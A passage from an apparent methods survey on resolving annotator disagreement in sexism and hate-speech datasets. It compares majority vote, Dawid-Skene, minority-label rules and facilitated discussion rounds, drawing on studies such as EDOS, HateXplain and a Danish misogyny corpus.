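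When items have correct answers, Dawid-Skene can recover them more often than majority vote does. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared the two in a simulation with 12 artificial annotators, two of whom were usually wrong. With five votes per item, majority vote recovered 87.3% of the correct labels and Dawid-Skene recovered 94.4%. A simpler method that weighted votes by reliability recovered 88.1%. When mediocre annotators replaced the two who were usually wrong, Dawid-Skene's lead over majority vote shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points. The lead was largest, at 8.7 to 10.8 points, when annotators made more errors on one category than on the other.

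The method also needs enough labels from each person to estimate their error rates. In a test on toxic comments, Singer and colleagues found that majority vote did better than weighting annotators by their measured accuracy. They attribute this to the annotators' high reliability and to the fact that many of them had labelled few comments.

A more serious problem for bias labels is that majority vote can reject a correct label when few annotators have the knowledge needed to give it. Suppose A, B and C label 100 posts. Twenty are openly sexist, 20 contain a coded sexist slur that only C knows, and 60 are harmless. C labels all 40 sexist posts correctly, while A and B notice only the 20 obvious ones.

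Majority vote first labels 20 posts sexist and 80 not sexist. By these labels, A and B appear to make no errors, while C appears to have called 20 of the 80 harmless posts sexist, a false-alarm rate of 25%. The method then gives A and B even more weight when it re-estimates the labels, so the 20 posts with the slur remain "not sexist" in this and all later rounds.

C's consistency doesn't help, because the method assumes annotators make errors independently. If C were right, A and B would each have missed half of the sexist posts. If they had missed them independently, they would have disagreed on about 20 posts, but they never disagreed. The method therefore counts their agreement as strong evidence that they are right, even though it comes from shared ignorance.

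How reliable an annotator appears can depend on who else is on the panel. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) gives the example of a very good annotator who shares items with five others. If three of the five are unreliable, the good annotator will look unreliable too.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tried Dawid-Skene on two sets of chatbot conversations that large panels had rated as safe or unsafe. The raters often disagreed, but the method assigned its label a probability above 99% for 92% of the conversations in one set and 98% in the other. It also estimated that raters recognised safe conversations only 50% to 61% of the time, little better than guessing. Kohli attributes these results to the method treating legitimate disagreement as incompetence. The raters who lost influence here saw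 less harm than the majority, so the method can work against any minority view, strict or lenient.

Kohli measured the results against the raters' original votes, and acknowledges that someone who believes each conversation has one true label could prefer Dawid-Skene's answers. Dawid-Skene is therefore best suited to prescriptive projects in which most annotators have the knowledge the task requires. Even then, it would be wise to review an annotator's labels before trusting a high estimated error rate, particularly if the "errors" all concern the same slur or stereotype.

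### Comparing the rules

To see how much the choice of rule matters, Dehghan and colleagues trained a language model on their Turkish tweets several times, using a different rule for the training labels each time. They then tested it on two sets of tweets held out from training. One contained only tweets on which all three annotators agreed, and the other also included tweets with a clear majority. The table shows some of the results as macro F1, a score out of 100 that gives every category equal weight.

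| Training data | Hate speech or not: unanimous test set | Hate speech or not: wider test set | Six categories: wider test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous tweets only | 88.0 | 73.2 | 48.7 |
| Tweets with a clear majority | 85.1 | 83.2 | 62.2 |
| All tweets, ties broken at random | 84.1 | 81.4 | 59.8 |
| All tweets, mildest tied label | 90.6 | 82.2 | 63.0 |
| All tweets, most severe tied label | 83.5 | 83.6 | 61.2 |

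Discarding every disputed tweet lowered the model's scores by far the most. On the wider test set, scores fell by ten points on whether a tweet was hate speech and by more than 13 on the six categories. Dehghan and colleagues conclude that teams should keep disputed items. Their results support this strongly for tweets with a two-to-one vote, but much less strongly for ties. Adding the tied tweets changed the scores on the wider test set by less than three points, and sometimes lowered them.

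No tie-breaking method was best in every test. When the task was to decide whether a tweet was hate speech, choosing the mildest label scored highest on tweets with unanimous labels, while choosing the most severe was slightly better on the wider set. With six categories, the mildest label did better on the wider set too. Sharing out votes helped in some tests and hurt in others. Differences of a point or two may well be due to chance.

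The comparison can't show which rule gives the most accurate labels, because the annotators' own votes determined the correct answers in both test sets. Neither set contained ties, so the experiment also couldn't test whether the mildest or most severe label was right for the tied tweets.

Muhumuza and colleagues found that disputed posts remain difficult for models even when the training data preserves the disagreement. On HateXplain, a model trained on majority labels was about 80% accurate on posts that annotators agreed on and 58% accurate on the rest. A model trained on soft labels had the same 22-point drop, so majority vote can't be the whole explanation. However, the majority-vote model was more confident in its mistakes on borderline posts, with an average confidence of 0.71, compared with 0.50 for a model that learned each annotator's labels separately. Three attempts to improve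 accuracy on borderline posts without changing the annotation also failed, and Muhumuza and colleagues argue that developers need to address the problem when they design the annotation.

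## When should a minority label be taken seriously?

An outvoted annotator may have noticed something the others missed, may have a different threshold for what counts as bias, or may have clicked the wrong button. The vote is two to one in all three cases, so a team needs other evidence to tell which dissents matter.

### What outvoted annotators choose

In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) examined the outvoted labels in two English datasets on sexism. One is *Call Me Sexist, But...*, a collection of tweets, for about 5,700 of which they had the separate votes of five crowdworkers. The other is EDOS, which contains 20,000 comments from Reddit and Gab, a platform popular with the far right. Three trained annotators decided whether each comment was sexist and, if so, placed it in one of four categories and then in one of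 11 finer types.

Pandya and colleagues compared three kinds of final label: the majority label, the minority label (the one the fewest annotators chose) and, for EDOS only, the expert label. If all annotators agreed on an item, it kept their label under the minority rule. The researchers paid particular attention to five types of sexism that they considered more harmful and harder to spot than most. The table shows how often each type appeared in EDOS.

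| Type of sexism | Minority label | Majority label | Expert label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of harm | 2.45% | 0.92% | 1.75% |
| Dehumanisation and sexual objectification | 10.33% | 6.54% | 5.69% |
| Backhanded compliments | 3.41% | 0.71% | 1.35% |
| Condescending explanations or advice | 4.59% | 0.92% | 1.15% |
| Support for mistreating individual women | 5.36% | 1.79% | 2.08% |
| All five | 26.13% | 10.88% | 12.02% |

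Pandya and colleagues take this as confirmation that minority labels often identify sexism that most annotators overlook. However, the minority rule makes rare labels more common even when the outvoted annotators are wrong. Suppose nine in 1,000 sexist comments really are condescending advice, and each of three annotators picks a wrong type at random 10% of the time. Majority vote labels about nine comments as condescending advice. The minority rule labels about 31, including 24 by mistake, because a single annotator's mistake becomes the final label and random mistakes are as likely to pick a rare type as a common one. Mistakes alone would raise the share from 0.9% to about 3.1%, most of the rise to the 4.6% in the table.

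The gap was also much smaller in Pandya and colleagues' test data, where condescending advice made up 4.1% of the minority labels, 3.3% of the majority labels and 2.2% of the expert labels.

Annotators have trouble with some of these types. According to *Explaining Matters* (2025), all three annotators agreed on the exact type for 33% of the EDOS test comments that contained casual gendered slurs, but for none of those that threatened harm. The test set had only 16 threats, so the result for threats is very uncertain.

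### How often experts side with the dissenter

The expert labels in EDOS look like strong support for majority vote.

| Level of detail | Expert label matches majority | Expert label matches minority |
|---|---|---|
| Sexist or not | 96.64% | 85.09% |
| Four categories | 85.36% | 44.89% |
| 11 types | 84.37% | 31.26% |

Much of this agreement follows from how the dataset's makers used their experts. Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) explain in *SemEval-2023 Task 10* that experts reviewed the yes-or-no question only when the vote was not unanimous, and the categories and types only when no two annotators agreed. Wherever two annotators agreed on a type, their choice became the "expert" label without expert review.

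When experts decided yes-or-no labels, their answer could match both the majority and the minority only if the annotators were unanimous. The experts' rates of agreement with the majority and with the minority add up to 181.73%, so about 81.7% of the comments were unanimous and 18.3% were disputed. The experts sided with a lone dissenter against the majority on 3.36% of all comments, or about 18% of the disputed ones. This is often enough that a dissenting label shouldn't be ignored, but far too rare to justify siding with the dissenter as a rule.

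Pandya and colleagues also conclude that majority vote tends to exclude people who are more sensitive to sexism, but their figures support this only weakly. Using the minority label instead of the majority label raised the share of tweets labelled "sexist" from 31.5% to 34.3%. The crowdworkers disagreed on 34% of the tweets, and the minority rule reverses the label on all of these. About 18% of the tweets must therefore have changed to "sexist" and about 16% to "not sexist", so the outvoted annotators saw less sexism than the majority almost as often as they saw more.

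### What models learn from minority labels

Small differences between sets of labels can lead to large differences in a trained model's output. Pandya and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on each set. BERT labelled 31.5% of the tweets sexist after training on the majority labels and 43.4% after training on the minority labels. For RoBERTa the figures were 28.3% and 48.6%. On EDOS, RoBERTa labelled 0.15% of comments as condescending advice when trained on majority labels, 0.47% when trained on expert labels and 2.45% when trained on minority labels. A rare type can thus be almost absent from a model's output even though it is present in the training data.

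Minority labels were also harder for the models to learn. On the tweets, the models scored about 68 out of 100 on macro F1 with minority labels and about 83 with majority labels. One likely reason is that the minority rule is inconsistent. It labels a tweet "sexist" if all five crowdworkers consider it sexist, but "not sexist" if only four do.

Pandya and colleagues suggest that whether to use the minority rule should depend on a project's purpose. The moderators of a video stream that tolerates no sexism may want to catch everything anyone might object to, while a large platform may want to be surer that most users would agree.

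### Valid opinion or noise?

To find out whether minority labels were worth keeping, Pandya and colleagues randomly sampled 100 disputed posts from each dataset. An expert called a minority label "valid" if a reason could explain and justify it, and "noise" if it was arbitrary, for example because the annotator had misunderstood the task or lost focus. The expert judged 69% of the disagreements in the tweets and 76% of those in EDOS to be valid. With samples of this size, each figure could be off by eight or nine points.

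One comment in the EDOS sample reads "Men should go to war and be police officers and women should not." An annotator labelled it a backhanded compliment, and the expert dismissed the label as noise because the comment contains no compliment. Another comment reads "Thank God my wife is not like that, this lady is crazy." Two annotators considered it not sexist, and the third chose "backhanded compliment". The expert accepted the third label because the writer praises one woman by belittling another. That is a generous reading, because Kirk and colleagues define a backhanded compliment as a remark that seems to compliment women while implying that they are inferior.

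As a second check, Pandya and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model now several generations old, whether each minority label was valid and, if so, why. It matched the expert 87% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds. If GPT-3.5 accepted about as many labels as the expert did, the two would have agreed on roughly 60% of posts by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.68. The question also made "yes" an easy answer, since a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any label.

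A single expert may judge a label defensible, but that doesn't show that the annotator had the expert's reason in mind or that the label was correct. EDOS was a prescriptive project, so a reasonable label can still break its annotation rules.

Most of the valid disagreements in EDOS arose because several types fitted the same comment and annotators could choose only one. For instance, a comment can dehumanise women and contain a slur. These disagreements had little to do with differing opinions about sexism, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that they may have skewed the results. All 19 EDOS annotators were women, so the disputes can't be explained by differences between men and women, the paper's example of groups that may disagree about what is sexist. In the tweets, the valid disagreements were closer to real differences of opinion. Many concerned compliments that compare women to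 delicate flowers, or slurs that the writer used casually.

### Different values or an unclear codebook?

Muhumuza and colleagues make a stronger claim about HateXplain. In the abstract of their workshop paper, they write that annotators disagree at the border between "hate speech" and "offensive" because they "hold different values about where hate begins". In the full text, they more cautiously describe the pattern as consistent with different thresholds and concede that, with three annotators per post, a split could also come from one person misreading the post.

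Of the 950 disputed test posts, 405 (42.6%) had votes only for "hate speech" and "offensive". The other 57.4% had at least one vote for "normal", so annotators disagreed more often about whether a post was harmful at all than about which harmful label it deserved. Disputes were most common among posts with the final label "offensive", at 67.9%, against 50.5% for "hate speech" and 35.5% for "normal". But "offensive" falls between the other two labels, so one would expect it to attract the most disputes whether the cause was different values, a vague rule or poor concentration.

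The 22-point fall in the models' accuracy on disputed posts doesn't show which of these causes led to the disagreement either, because any of them would make the final labels harder to predict.

Annotators who chose different labels at the border often highlighted many of the same words to explain their choices. For each such pair, Muhumuza and colleagues divided the number of words that both annotators had highlighted by the number that at least one had. The result was above 0.5 for 58.2% of the pairs, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. Muhumuza and colleagues argue that inattentive annotators would not have done this, so the two must have read the same evidence and judged it differently.

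The way the highlights were collected weakens this argument. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) reports that annotators were asked for highlights only after the vote, and only on posts that the majority had found hateful or offensive. They had to mark the words that could justify the final label, so someone who had voted "offensive" and lost might have been explaining why the post was hate speech. Mathew and colleagues couldn't always get the original annotator to do the highlighting. They also found the posts by searching for words from a list of hateful and offensive terms, so many posts contain an obvious slur that anybody would mark. Pairs of annotators who had chosen the same label overlapped no more in their highlights than pairs who had chosen different ones (0.57 and 0.59 on average), which suggests that the highlights reveal little about why people chose their labels.

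Even if two annotators weighed the same slur and reached different conclusions, an unclear codebook could be the reason. Mathew and colleagues gave their crowdworkers a definition of each category and several examples, and used a trial round to select 253 of 621 people. Krippendorff's alpha was still only 0.46. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a later check of 597 test posts on which a model had disagreed with the HateXplain label. Two researchers judged 335 of the labels doubtful. Some posts labelled "normal" insulted a group, some labelled "hate speech" had no clear target, and the distinction between "offensive" and "hate speech" was inconsistent. Because the check covered only these disagreements, it does not show how common doubtful labels are in the rest of the dataset.

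Röttger and colleagues' experiment with detailed guidelines also suggests that a better codebook could remove much of this disagreement. The resulting agreement wouldn't prove that the annotators shared values, because people can apply a rule they disagree with. Most likely, the original codebook was vague about borderline cases and annotators decided them according to their own views, so the disagreement came from both the codebook and their differing values.

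HateXplain's records could help show whether a minority label comes from carelessness or from a different standard, since 106 annotators each labelled at least 50 of the training posts. If some annotators are consistently stricter than others on similar posts, carelessness is an unlikely cause. Researchers could then give the strict and lenient annotators a precise rule and have them label new posts. If the gap closed, a project that needs one standard could get it by improving the codebook.

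### When annotators sort their own disagreements

Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) took a more direct approach in *ToxiREX* and asked the annotators themselves. They built a dataset of Reddit comments in six languages. Three annotators read each comment within its thread and answered questions about what it implied, such as whom it was about, whether it described a situation, a quality or a behaviour, and whether this was positive or negative. The dataset covers toxic language in general, which includes social bias but also political insults.

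The annotators of the English comments later went back over their disagreements with everyone's answers in front of them. They corrected their own errors and sorted the remaining differences into compatible answers, which could all be correct at once, and subjective ones, in which each answer rested on a valid reading of the comment. Some differences fitted neither group. Where the annotators sorted a disagreement differently, they settled it partly by majority vote and partly by discussion. These are the results when all the answers about a comment are taken together:

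| Outcome | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identical answers from the start | 2 | 4% |
| Errors only | 3 | 6% |
| Compatible answers, with or without errors | 15 | 32% |
| Subjective readings, alone or with the causes above | 17 | 36% |
| At least one difference that fitted none of these | 10 | 21% |

In one comment, the writer wondered whether an earthquake in Turkey was a punishment from God and criticised President Erdoğan for abandoning secularism. One of three annotators recorded harm to Muslim Turks, and the other two recorded bad behaviour by Erdoğan or his government. All three agreed that the comment implied both, so a majority vote would have discarded a correct answer.

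The share of disagreements caused by error depended heavily on the question. The annotators had originally differed on whether the implication was positive, neutral or negative for 21 comments, and they attributed ten of those disagreements to error alone. Simple questions with few possible answers may produce fewer disagreements, but a larger proportion of them may be mistakes.

The analysis covered only 47 of the 499 English comments. Schouten and colleagues chose comments that all three annotators agreed had a toxic implication, which excluded the most basic dispute, over whether a comment is toxic at all. They had also told annotators to describe whatever they considered the main implication, which made compatible answers likely. People who review their own work may also prefer to call a slip a "valid reading", especially once they have had time to think of a justification. The 6% is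 therefore better read as a minimum.

### Making the minority vote the rule

At least one project has used minority labels as its final labels. In *Online Anti-sexist Speech*, Dutta and Banducci (2025) collected 1,343 tweets about women in the British Parliament and classified them as sexist, anti-sexist or neither. An anti-sexist tweet challenges sexism, often in language as angry as that of the tweets it opposes. One person labelled each of the first 833 tweets. For each of the other 510, three annotators from a group of nine gender studies experts voted, and the label with the fewest votes became the final label.

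Dutta and Banducci wanted to preserve less common interpretations, and they argue that majority vote needs large panels and may still fail to reflect the range of views. They also set an order for three-way ties: "sexist" first, then "neither", then "anti-sexist". They didn't need it, because no tweet received votes for both "sexist" and "anti-sexist". Every disagreement was between one of these and "neither". (Their formula selects the label with the fewest votes out of all three. Taken literally, it would often choose a label that nobody had voted for, so they presumably counted only labels with at least one vote.)

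The rule favours the minority label, even when that label is "neither". If one annotator says "sexist" and two say "neither", the tweet is labelled sexist. But if two say "sexist" and one says "neither", it is labelled "neither", which overrules two experts. A rule that one "sexist" vote is enough would at least label the second tweet sexist.

A greater danger is that the minority rule gives careless annotators more influence. Suppose two annotators label every post correctly and a third chooses "sexist" or "not sexist" by tossing a coin. The third person has no effect under majority vote, but under the minority rule that person decides every disputed post, always wrongly, so half of all the final labels are wrong. The rule also does damage when annotators are more careful. If three independent annotators are again each right 80% of the time, their majority is right on 89.6% of posts. The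 minority rule is right only when all three are correct (51.2%) or when exactly one is (9.6%), a total of 60.8%. Choosing one annotator at random would give the right label 80% of the time.

Dutta and Banducci used the labels to test five language models and found that the models often misclassified anti-sexist tweets. But on a tweet with a split vote, a model that agreed with two of the three experts would have counted as wrong.

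### Signs that a dissent carries information

A minority label deserves more attention if the annotator can give a reason for it. *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a way to test such reasons, though its task was unrelated to bias. Annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They labeled 500 items and explained each label. In a second round, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense. A label counted as an error if the annotator no longer accepted their own explanation for it, even if a colleague found it convincing. The two rounds took each person about 41 hours, or roughly five minutes per item, so a bias project might use the method only for disputed posts.

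The reason for a minority label should point to something other people can check. On the Danish joke, C could cite the wording that makes the companies the target. "It didn't bother me" would be a good answer in an opinion survey, but people on a prescriptive project couldn't check it. A reason C wrote down while labelling is also better evidence than one somebody else supplied afterwards, as in Pandya and colleagues' check.

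Dissents that form a pattern across items are less likely to be accidental than a single dissent. Suppose annotator C dissents on five posts out of 100, and all five contain a hashtag that appears in only ten of the posts. If the dissents were random slips, the chance of this would be about one in 300,000. However, a team that searches hundreds of words for patterns should expect to find some by luck. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical method for detecting systematic disagreement between groups of annotators. In simulations, its estimates of each annotator's competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, and the method did about equally well for majority and minority groups. It was less reliable when an item had few annotators from the minority group, as is usual on a panel of three.

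An annotator's consistency is weak evidence that their minority labels are sincere. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) reports that people who click through a subjective task without reading it are often less random than honest annotators, because they may answer "no" every time. Common methods for removing such people were better at catching random clicking than fixed answers, and some were far more likely than others to remove honest dissenters. A pattern of dissent should be taken seriously when it depends on what the posts contain, as it does in C's dissents on the hashtag but not in a long run of "no" answers.

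Relevant knowledge is a third sign, and often the easiest to check. An annotator who knows what the Danish "seat belt" hashtag means can explain it to the others in a sentence, and they can look it up. Such knowledge may come from study or lived experience, but it should concern the post in question, since a general qualification doesn't guarantee agreement. In *ConvAbuse* (2021), a dataset of conversations with chatbots, all eight annotators were students of gender studies and of similar age, yet their agreement on sexism reached an alpha of only 0.63.

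Finally, a team can ask the annotator to label the post again without seeing the first answer. Suppose that half of C's dissents are slips and half are settled views, and that C repeats 10% of the slips and 90% of the settled views. Then a dissent that C repeats is a settled view nine times out of ten. *ConvAbuse* reports that on one task, annotators agreed little with one another but moderately with their own earlier labels, and takes this to mean that the task was highly subjective. A repeated label can still come from a misunderstanding, because someone who has misread the codebook will usually misread it the same way again.

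Annotators may also hide their disagreement. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir et al.) describes crowdworkers who give the answer they think the client wants because they could lose pay if they don't. HateXplain, for example, was open only to workers whose earlier clients had approved at least 95% of their work. Under these conditions, one dissenting label may represent the view of several annotators who voted with the majority they expected.

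### The case for discounting it

Most minority labels probably shouldn't change the final label. The EDOS experts upheld the annotators' majority label on about four in five disputed comments, and those annotators were trained and had passed a difficult test. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as unwanted variation that hides an item's true label, and lists lapses of attention and unclear guidelines among its causes. On this view, the right response to a label produced by noise is to correct the mistake or clarify the guidelines rather than keep the label as a "perspective".

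An annotator can also show all four signs and still be wrong by the project's standard. Someone who believes that a wife owes her husband obedience may label every comment that says so "not sexist", give the same labels a year later, know the tradition behind the belief well and explain their reasoning clearly. A descriptive project should record that opinion, but a prescriptive project whose codebook treats such comments as sexist should overrule it and at most consider adding another example to the codebook.

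Annotators disagreed on about a third of the tweets that Pandya and colleagues studied and on nearly half of the HateXplain training posts, so few teams would have time to collect reasons and second labels for every dissent. A faster approach is to start by using a computer to find patterns in the existing votes. If one annotator's dissents cluster around a particular term, group or kind of joke, the team can ask that person to explain a few of them and relabel a few more. When a project needs a single label, the team can reasonably keep the majority label where dissents are scattered and unexplained.

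## How is a facilitated discussion round run, and which labels does it change?

Meetings to settle disagreements were rare in Wang and colleagues' survey. The projects that hold them differ in which items they discuss, who leads the discussion and what happens if annotators still disagree.

### The Danish misogyny project

The Danish joke comes from a project that relied heavily on discussion. Zeinert and colleagues spent about ten months collecting and labelling posts from Facebook, Twitter and Reddit. They employed seven full-time annotators, looking for people of different genders, ages, dialects and occupations. They also recruited a facilitator trained in ethnography, the close study of how people live and understand their world. Of these eight people, six were women, five were under 30, and three were of Persian, Arab or Polish ethnicity. Their backgrounds ranged from linguistics and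 anthropology to health and film.

Zeinert and colleagues organised the work in these steps:

1. Each annotator read the guidelines and labelled about 150 posts alone. The group then discussed the results.
2. Two or three annotators labelled each new post separately. They could also flag a post for discussion.
3. Where annotators disagreed, each could first change their own label.
4. The group discussed disagreements and flagged posts at weekly meetings, and the facilitator helped to clear up misunderstandings.
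5. The team added difficult cases to the codebook, with the outcome if there was one.
6. After about 7,000 posts, annotators worked mostly alone. Randomly chosen pairs still labelled 15% of the posts in common, so the team could keep measuring agreement.

Flags are useful because annotators can agree on a label even when some of them are unsure. For example, three annotators may all choose "not abusive" for a post with an unfamiliar hashtag, and the vote count would not show that one of them was guessing.

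They became even more important after step 6. If the 15% overlap held to the end, a single person labelled about 17,800 of the 27,900 posts in the finished dataset. Those posts had no second label to disagree with the first, so they would have reached a meeting only if their annotator flagged them. Most of the final labels therefore depend on how well each annotator applied what the group had already worked out.

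The meetings changed the codebook as well as the labels. They led to the entries on hashtags, quotations and "the media", and the team also dropped "derailing", a type of misogyny from an earlier scheme, because no post fitted it. Zeinert and colleagues partly credit the discussions with the detection of neosexism, the most common type, with about 1,300 posts. The team had added that category before annotation began, after reading research on sexism in Denmark, so the meetings may have helped annotators to recognise neosexism but didn't introduce the category.

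The full codebook was 17 pages long. In a survey after the project, most annotators said they had consulted it mainly when they were unsure about a post. For other posts, they presumably relied on memory and on what they had learned in the meetings.

### What the agreement figures can show

Zeinert and colleagues measured agreement by comparing the sequences of labels that annotators gave to each post. If one annotator chose "abusive" and "untargeted" and another chose "abusive" and "group", the pair scored 0.5. On the paper's graph, the average score rises from 0.40 to 0.71 over the first five measurements and then stays at about 0.7, although the text gives the lowest score as 0.5. Agreement fell in the second-to-last round, which Zeinert and colleagues attribute to a switch to longer Reddit posts.

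The meetings probably contributed to the rise in agreement, but the annotators were also gaining practice, and the project had no comparison group that practised without meeting. The measurement also changed, because the team compared three annotators per post until about 7,000 posts and two after that. If a label counted as shared only when all the annotators being compared had chosen it, the switch to pairs would have raised the score even if nobody had labelled differently.

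The score also doesn't correct for chance agreement. About 73% of the finished dataset is not abusive, so two people who chose "not abusive" at random at that rate would both choose it, and so match perfectly, on about 53% of posts. The final Fleiss' kappas, which do correct for chance, were 0.58 for whether a post was abusive, 0.54 for its target and 0.54 for whether it was misogynistic. It would help to know whether these were calculated from the original or revised labels.

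For comparison, *Using psychological theory to ground guidelines for the annotation of misogynistic language* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.68 with a codebook based on psychological research. The two projects labelled different posts with different categories, so this doesn't show that psychological theory works better than meetings.

### Most corrections were individual

Zeinert and colleagues also counted the disagreements and flagged posts that they resolved.

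| How the case was resolved | Cases |
|---|---|
| Annotator corrected the label individually | 417 |
| Group solved it | 169 |
| Discussion round | 69 |
| Discussion after the pilot | 125 |

According to the paper's text, annotators corrected 75% of disagreements individually and settled 25% in discussion, but the counts put the individual share at 64% without the pilot and 53% with it. In each case, more than half of the corrections came from annotators rechecking their own labels.

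Many of these were probably slips or misread rules, which an annotator can fix without hearing an argument. Some annotators may have given way because they knew a colleague disagreed, and earlier meetings may also have taught them what to look for. It still makes sense to ask for individual revisions before scheduling a meeting, since this takes little effort and leaves more time for the difficult posts.

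The table seems to cover only part of the disagreement. Because the agreement score never rose above 0.71, annotators must have differed on at least 29% of the posts that several of them labelled. That is about 2,000 of the first 7,000 posts, but the table lists only 780 cases. Either many disagreements never reached revision, or one case sometimes stood for several similar posts. The counts also don't show how often the group adopted a minority label, so we can't tell whether someone in C's position usually persuaded the others.

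### Discussing every difference

For *An Expert Annotated Dataset for the Detection of Online Misogyny* (2021), Guest, Vidgen and colleagues took far more disagreements to a meeting. Six trained annotators labelled 6,383 Reddit posts and comments, reading each within its conversation. Two people labelled 43% of the entries and three labelled the rest. The annotators chose categories and subcategories and highlighted the words that justified their choice.

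The team accepted a label without discussion only if the annotations were identical, including the highlighted words. Two annotators who both chose "derogation" but highlighted different phrases therefore had to discuss the entry. The group discussed each difference at weekly meetings until it reached a consensus. The procedure had no separate outcome for disputes that the group couldn't settle.

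The facilitator, a PhD researcher who had developed the categories, was responsible for encouraging discussion and making sure that the final labels reflected the categories as defined.

The annotators often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa was 0.48 for whether an entry was misogynistic, and for the individual categories it ranged from 0.15 for misogynistic personal attacks to 0.56 for misogynistic insults. It was 0.18 for counter speech, a label that the meetings removed from almost every entry that had it.

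### From 188 counter-speech labels to ten

Counter speech is a comment that challenges earlier misogynistic abuse in the same conversation, for example by calling it sexist. The annotators originally applied this label 188 times, to 149 entries. One annotator made 39% of these labels, or about 73. Only ten cases remained after the meetings.

The group did more than correct one annotator who overused the counter-speech label. The other five annotators had applied it about 115 times, and some of them chose the same entries. If nobody applied it more than once to the same entry, then between 20 and 39 entries must have received it from at least two people. No entry had more than three annotators, so a majority vote would have kept the label on all of these. The meetings therefore rejected at least half of the counter-speech labels that had majority support.

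Many of the original labels were probably errors. A comment that speaks well of women without responding to earlier abuse isn't counter speech under the definition. Guest and colleagues report that annotators needed time to learn this distinction and used the label less over the first few weeks. In a prescriptive project, removing such labels corrects the data.

However, some of the rejected labels may have come from a reasonable interpretation. A reply can be counter speech only if the comment it answers is misogynistic, and annotators often disagreed about that. For example, an annotator might consider a comment sexist and label the reply "counter speech". If the group then decides that the comment wasn't misogynistic, the reply loses its label too, even if the reply's writer was plainly objecting to sexism.

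The group also seems to have applied a stricter standard for counter speech than the paper's definition. Guest and colleagues describe some comments as critical of misogyny but "not actively enough" to count. One such comment mocks a man's unrealistic standards for women's looks. The definition doesn't specify how active a challenge must be, and it even includes comments that merely offer a different perspective. The meetings probably both corrected mistakes and removed a broader understanding of counter speech. Losing that broader understanding could be a serious problem for a study of how people object to sexism.

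New annotators who hadn't seen the earlier labels could test this by applying the final codebook to the 149 entries, mixed with others. If they also found about ten cases of counter speech, the written definition would be enough to explain the change. If they found many more, the stricter boundary would depend mainly on what people remembered from the meetings. The test is possible because Guest and colleagues released the original labels alongside the final ones. It would be worth extending to other categories, because the paper gives before-and-after figures only for counter speech.

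The make-up of the group also matters. Five of the six annotators shared their demographic details, and all five were white, British and aged between 18 and 29. People with similar backgrounds can discuss an entry at length and still lack the knowledge to interpret it. The Danish team tried to recruit different kinds of people partly to avoid this.

### Letting annotators choose what to discuss

Discussing every disagreement takes a lot of time. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, let annotators choose which disagreements to discuss in a meeting. The annotators labelled 1,954 short audio clips in English and Spanish as toxic or not. Toxicity included profanity and threats as well as hate speech, so the task was broader than labelling social bias. Each language had three annotators, all contributors to the paper.

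| Stage | What annotators did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Initial labels | Each person chose "Yes", "No" or "Cannot say" | 66% unanimous, 32% with a two-to-one majority, 2% with three different answers |
| Individual review | Each person checked the majority label and flagged it if they disagreed | 7% of clips flagged for discussion |
| Group review | The person who had flagged a clip explained why, and the group discussed it | A final label, or "No consensus" |

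Clips with three different answers went to the group automatically. Even if every flagged clip had been a two-to-one vote, the majority label would have stood without a meeting in almost four in five such votes. Some of the outvoted annotators had probably noticed their own mistake, and others may have felt that the clip wasn't worth arguing about. Seeing the majority label could also have influenced them, just as a model's suggestions can influence the people checking them.

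Still, this procedure protects minority labels better than a simple vote does, because one objection is enough to reopen the decision. The dissenter also speaks first. For the Danish joke, C would see that the majority had chosen "misogynistic" and could either accept that label or explain to A and B why the companies are the target.

Bell and colleagues distinguish between two ways in which a discussion can end without a yes or no. "Cannot say" means that the annotators agree that the clip doesn't contain enough information, for example if A, B and C all concluded that nobody could tell whom the joke was mocking. "No consensus" means that they still disagree, for example if A and B still found the joke misogynistic and C still didn't. In the final data, 40 clips were labelled "Cannot say" and eight "No consensus". A team that forced a single answer in both cases would lose this distinction,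 which matters because the missing context might resolve the first case but not necessarily the second.

Several of the disputed clips involved prejudice. In one, a speaker says "you just gotta stop being gay and God will be okay with you". The annotators weren't sure whether this was the speaker's own view or a report of what others say, but they eventually labelled it toxic. For a clip containing a racial slur, they chose "Cannot say", because the slur might have been reclaimed and they had been instructed not to guess the speaker's identity.

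Discussion often helped because the group listened to the original audio again, which made many clips that had seemed ambiguous clearer. In other cases, longer recordings would have helped more than further discussion, because the clips lasted only two to eight seconds and often cut off mid-sentence.

The 66% agreement at the first stage didn't come from fully independent labelling, because annotators met often during that stage to discuss problem cases and refine the guidelines.

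### When discussion changes the categories

Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, used discussions to redesign the labels themselves. Six annotators, four of them neurodivergent, labelled sentences from Twitter and Reddit for prejudice against autistic people. After each round, the group discussed the sentences they had disagreed on most. Rizvi didn't tell the annotators their agreement scores, so that the scores wouldn't influence the discussion. Each round used new sentences, so annotators couldn't raise agreement by repeating answers they had already discussed.

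The original labels were "explicitly ableist", "implicitly ableist" and "not ableist", where ableism means prejudice against disabled people. At the annotators' request, the team added a label for unrelated sentences and then separated prejudice against autistic people from ableism in general. These finer distinctions caused further disputes. Many insults target more than one group, and annotators disagreed about what "explicit" meant. Some looked for slurs, while others considered how much harm a sentence might do. In a final session, the annotators designed their own scheme and settled on two categories, anti-autistic and not anti-autistic.

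Agreement rose from −0.3 in the first round, which is worse than chance, to 0.2 in the second and eventually to a moderate level. Rizvi reduced the labels from every round to two categories before comparing them, so the rise isn't simply due to having fewer labels to choose from. As in the Danish project, though, the annotators gained experience while the guidelines improved.

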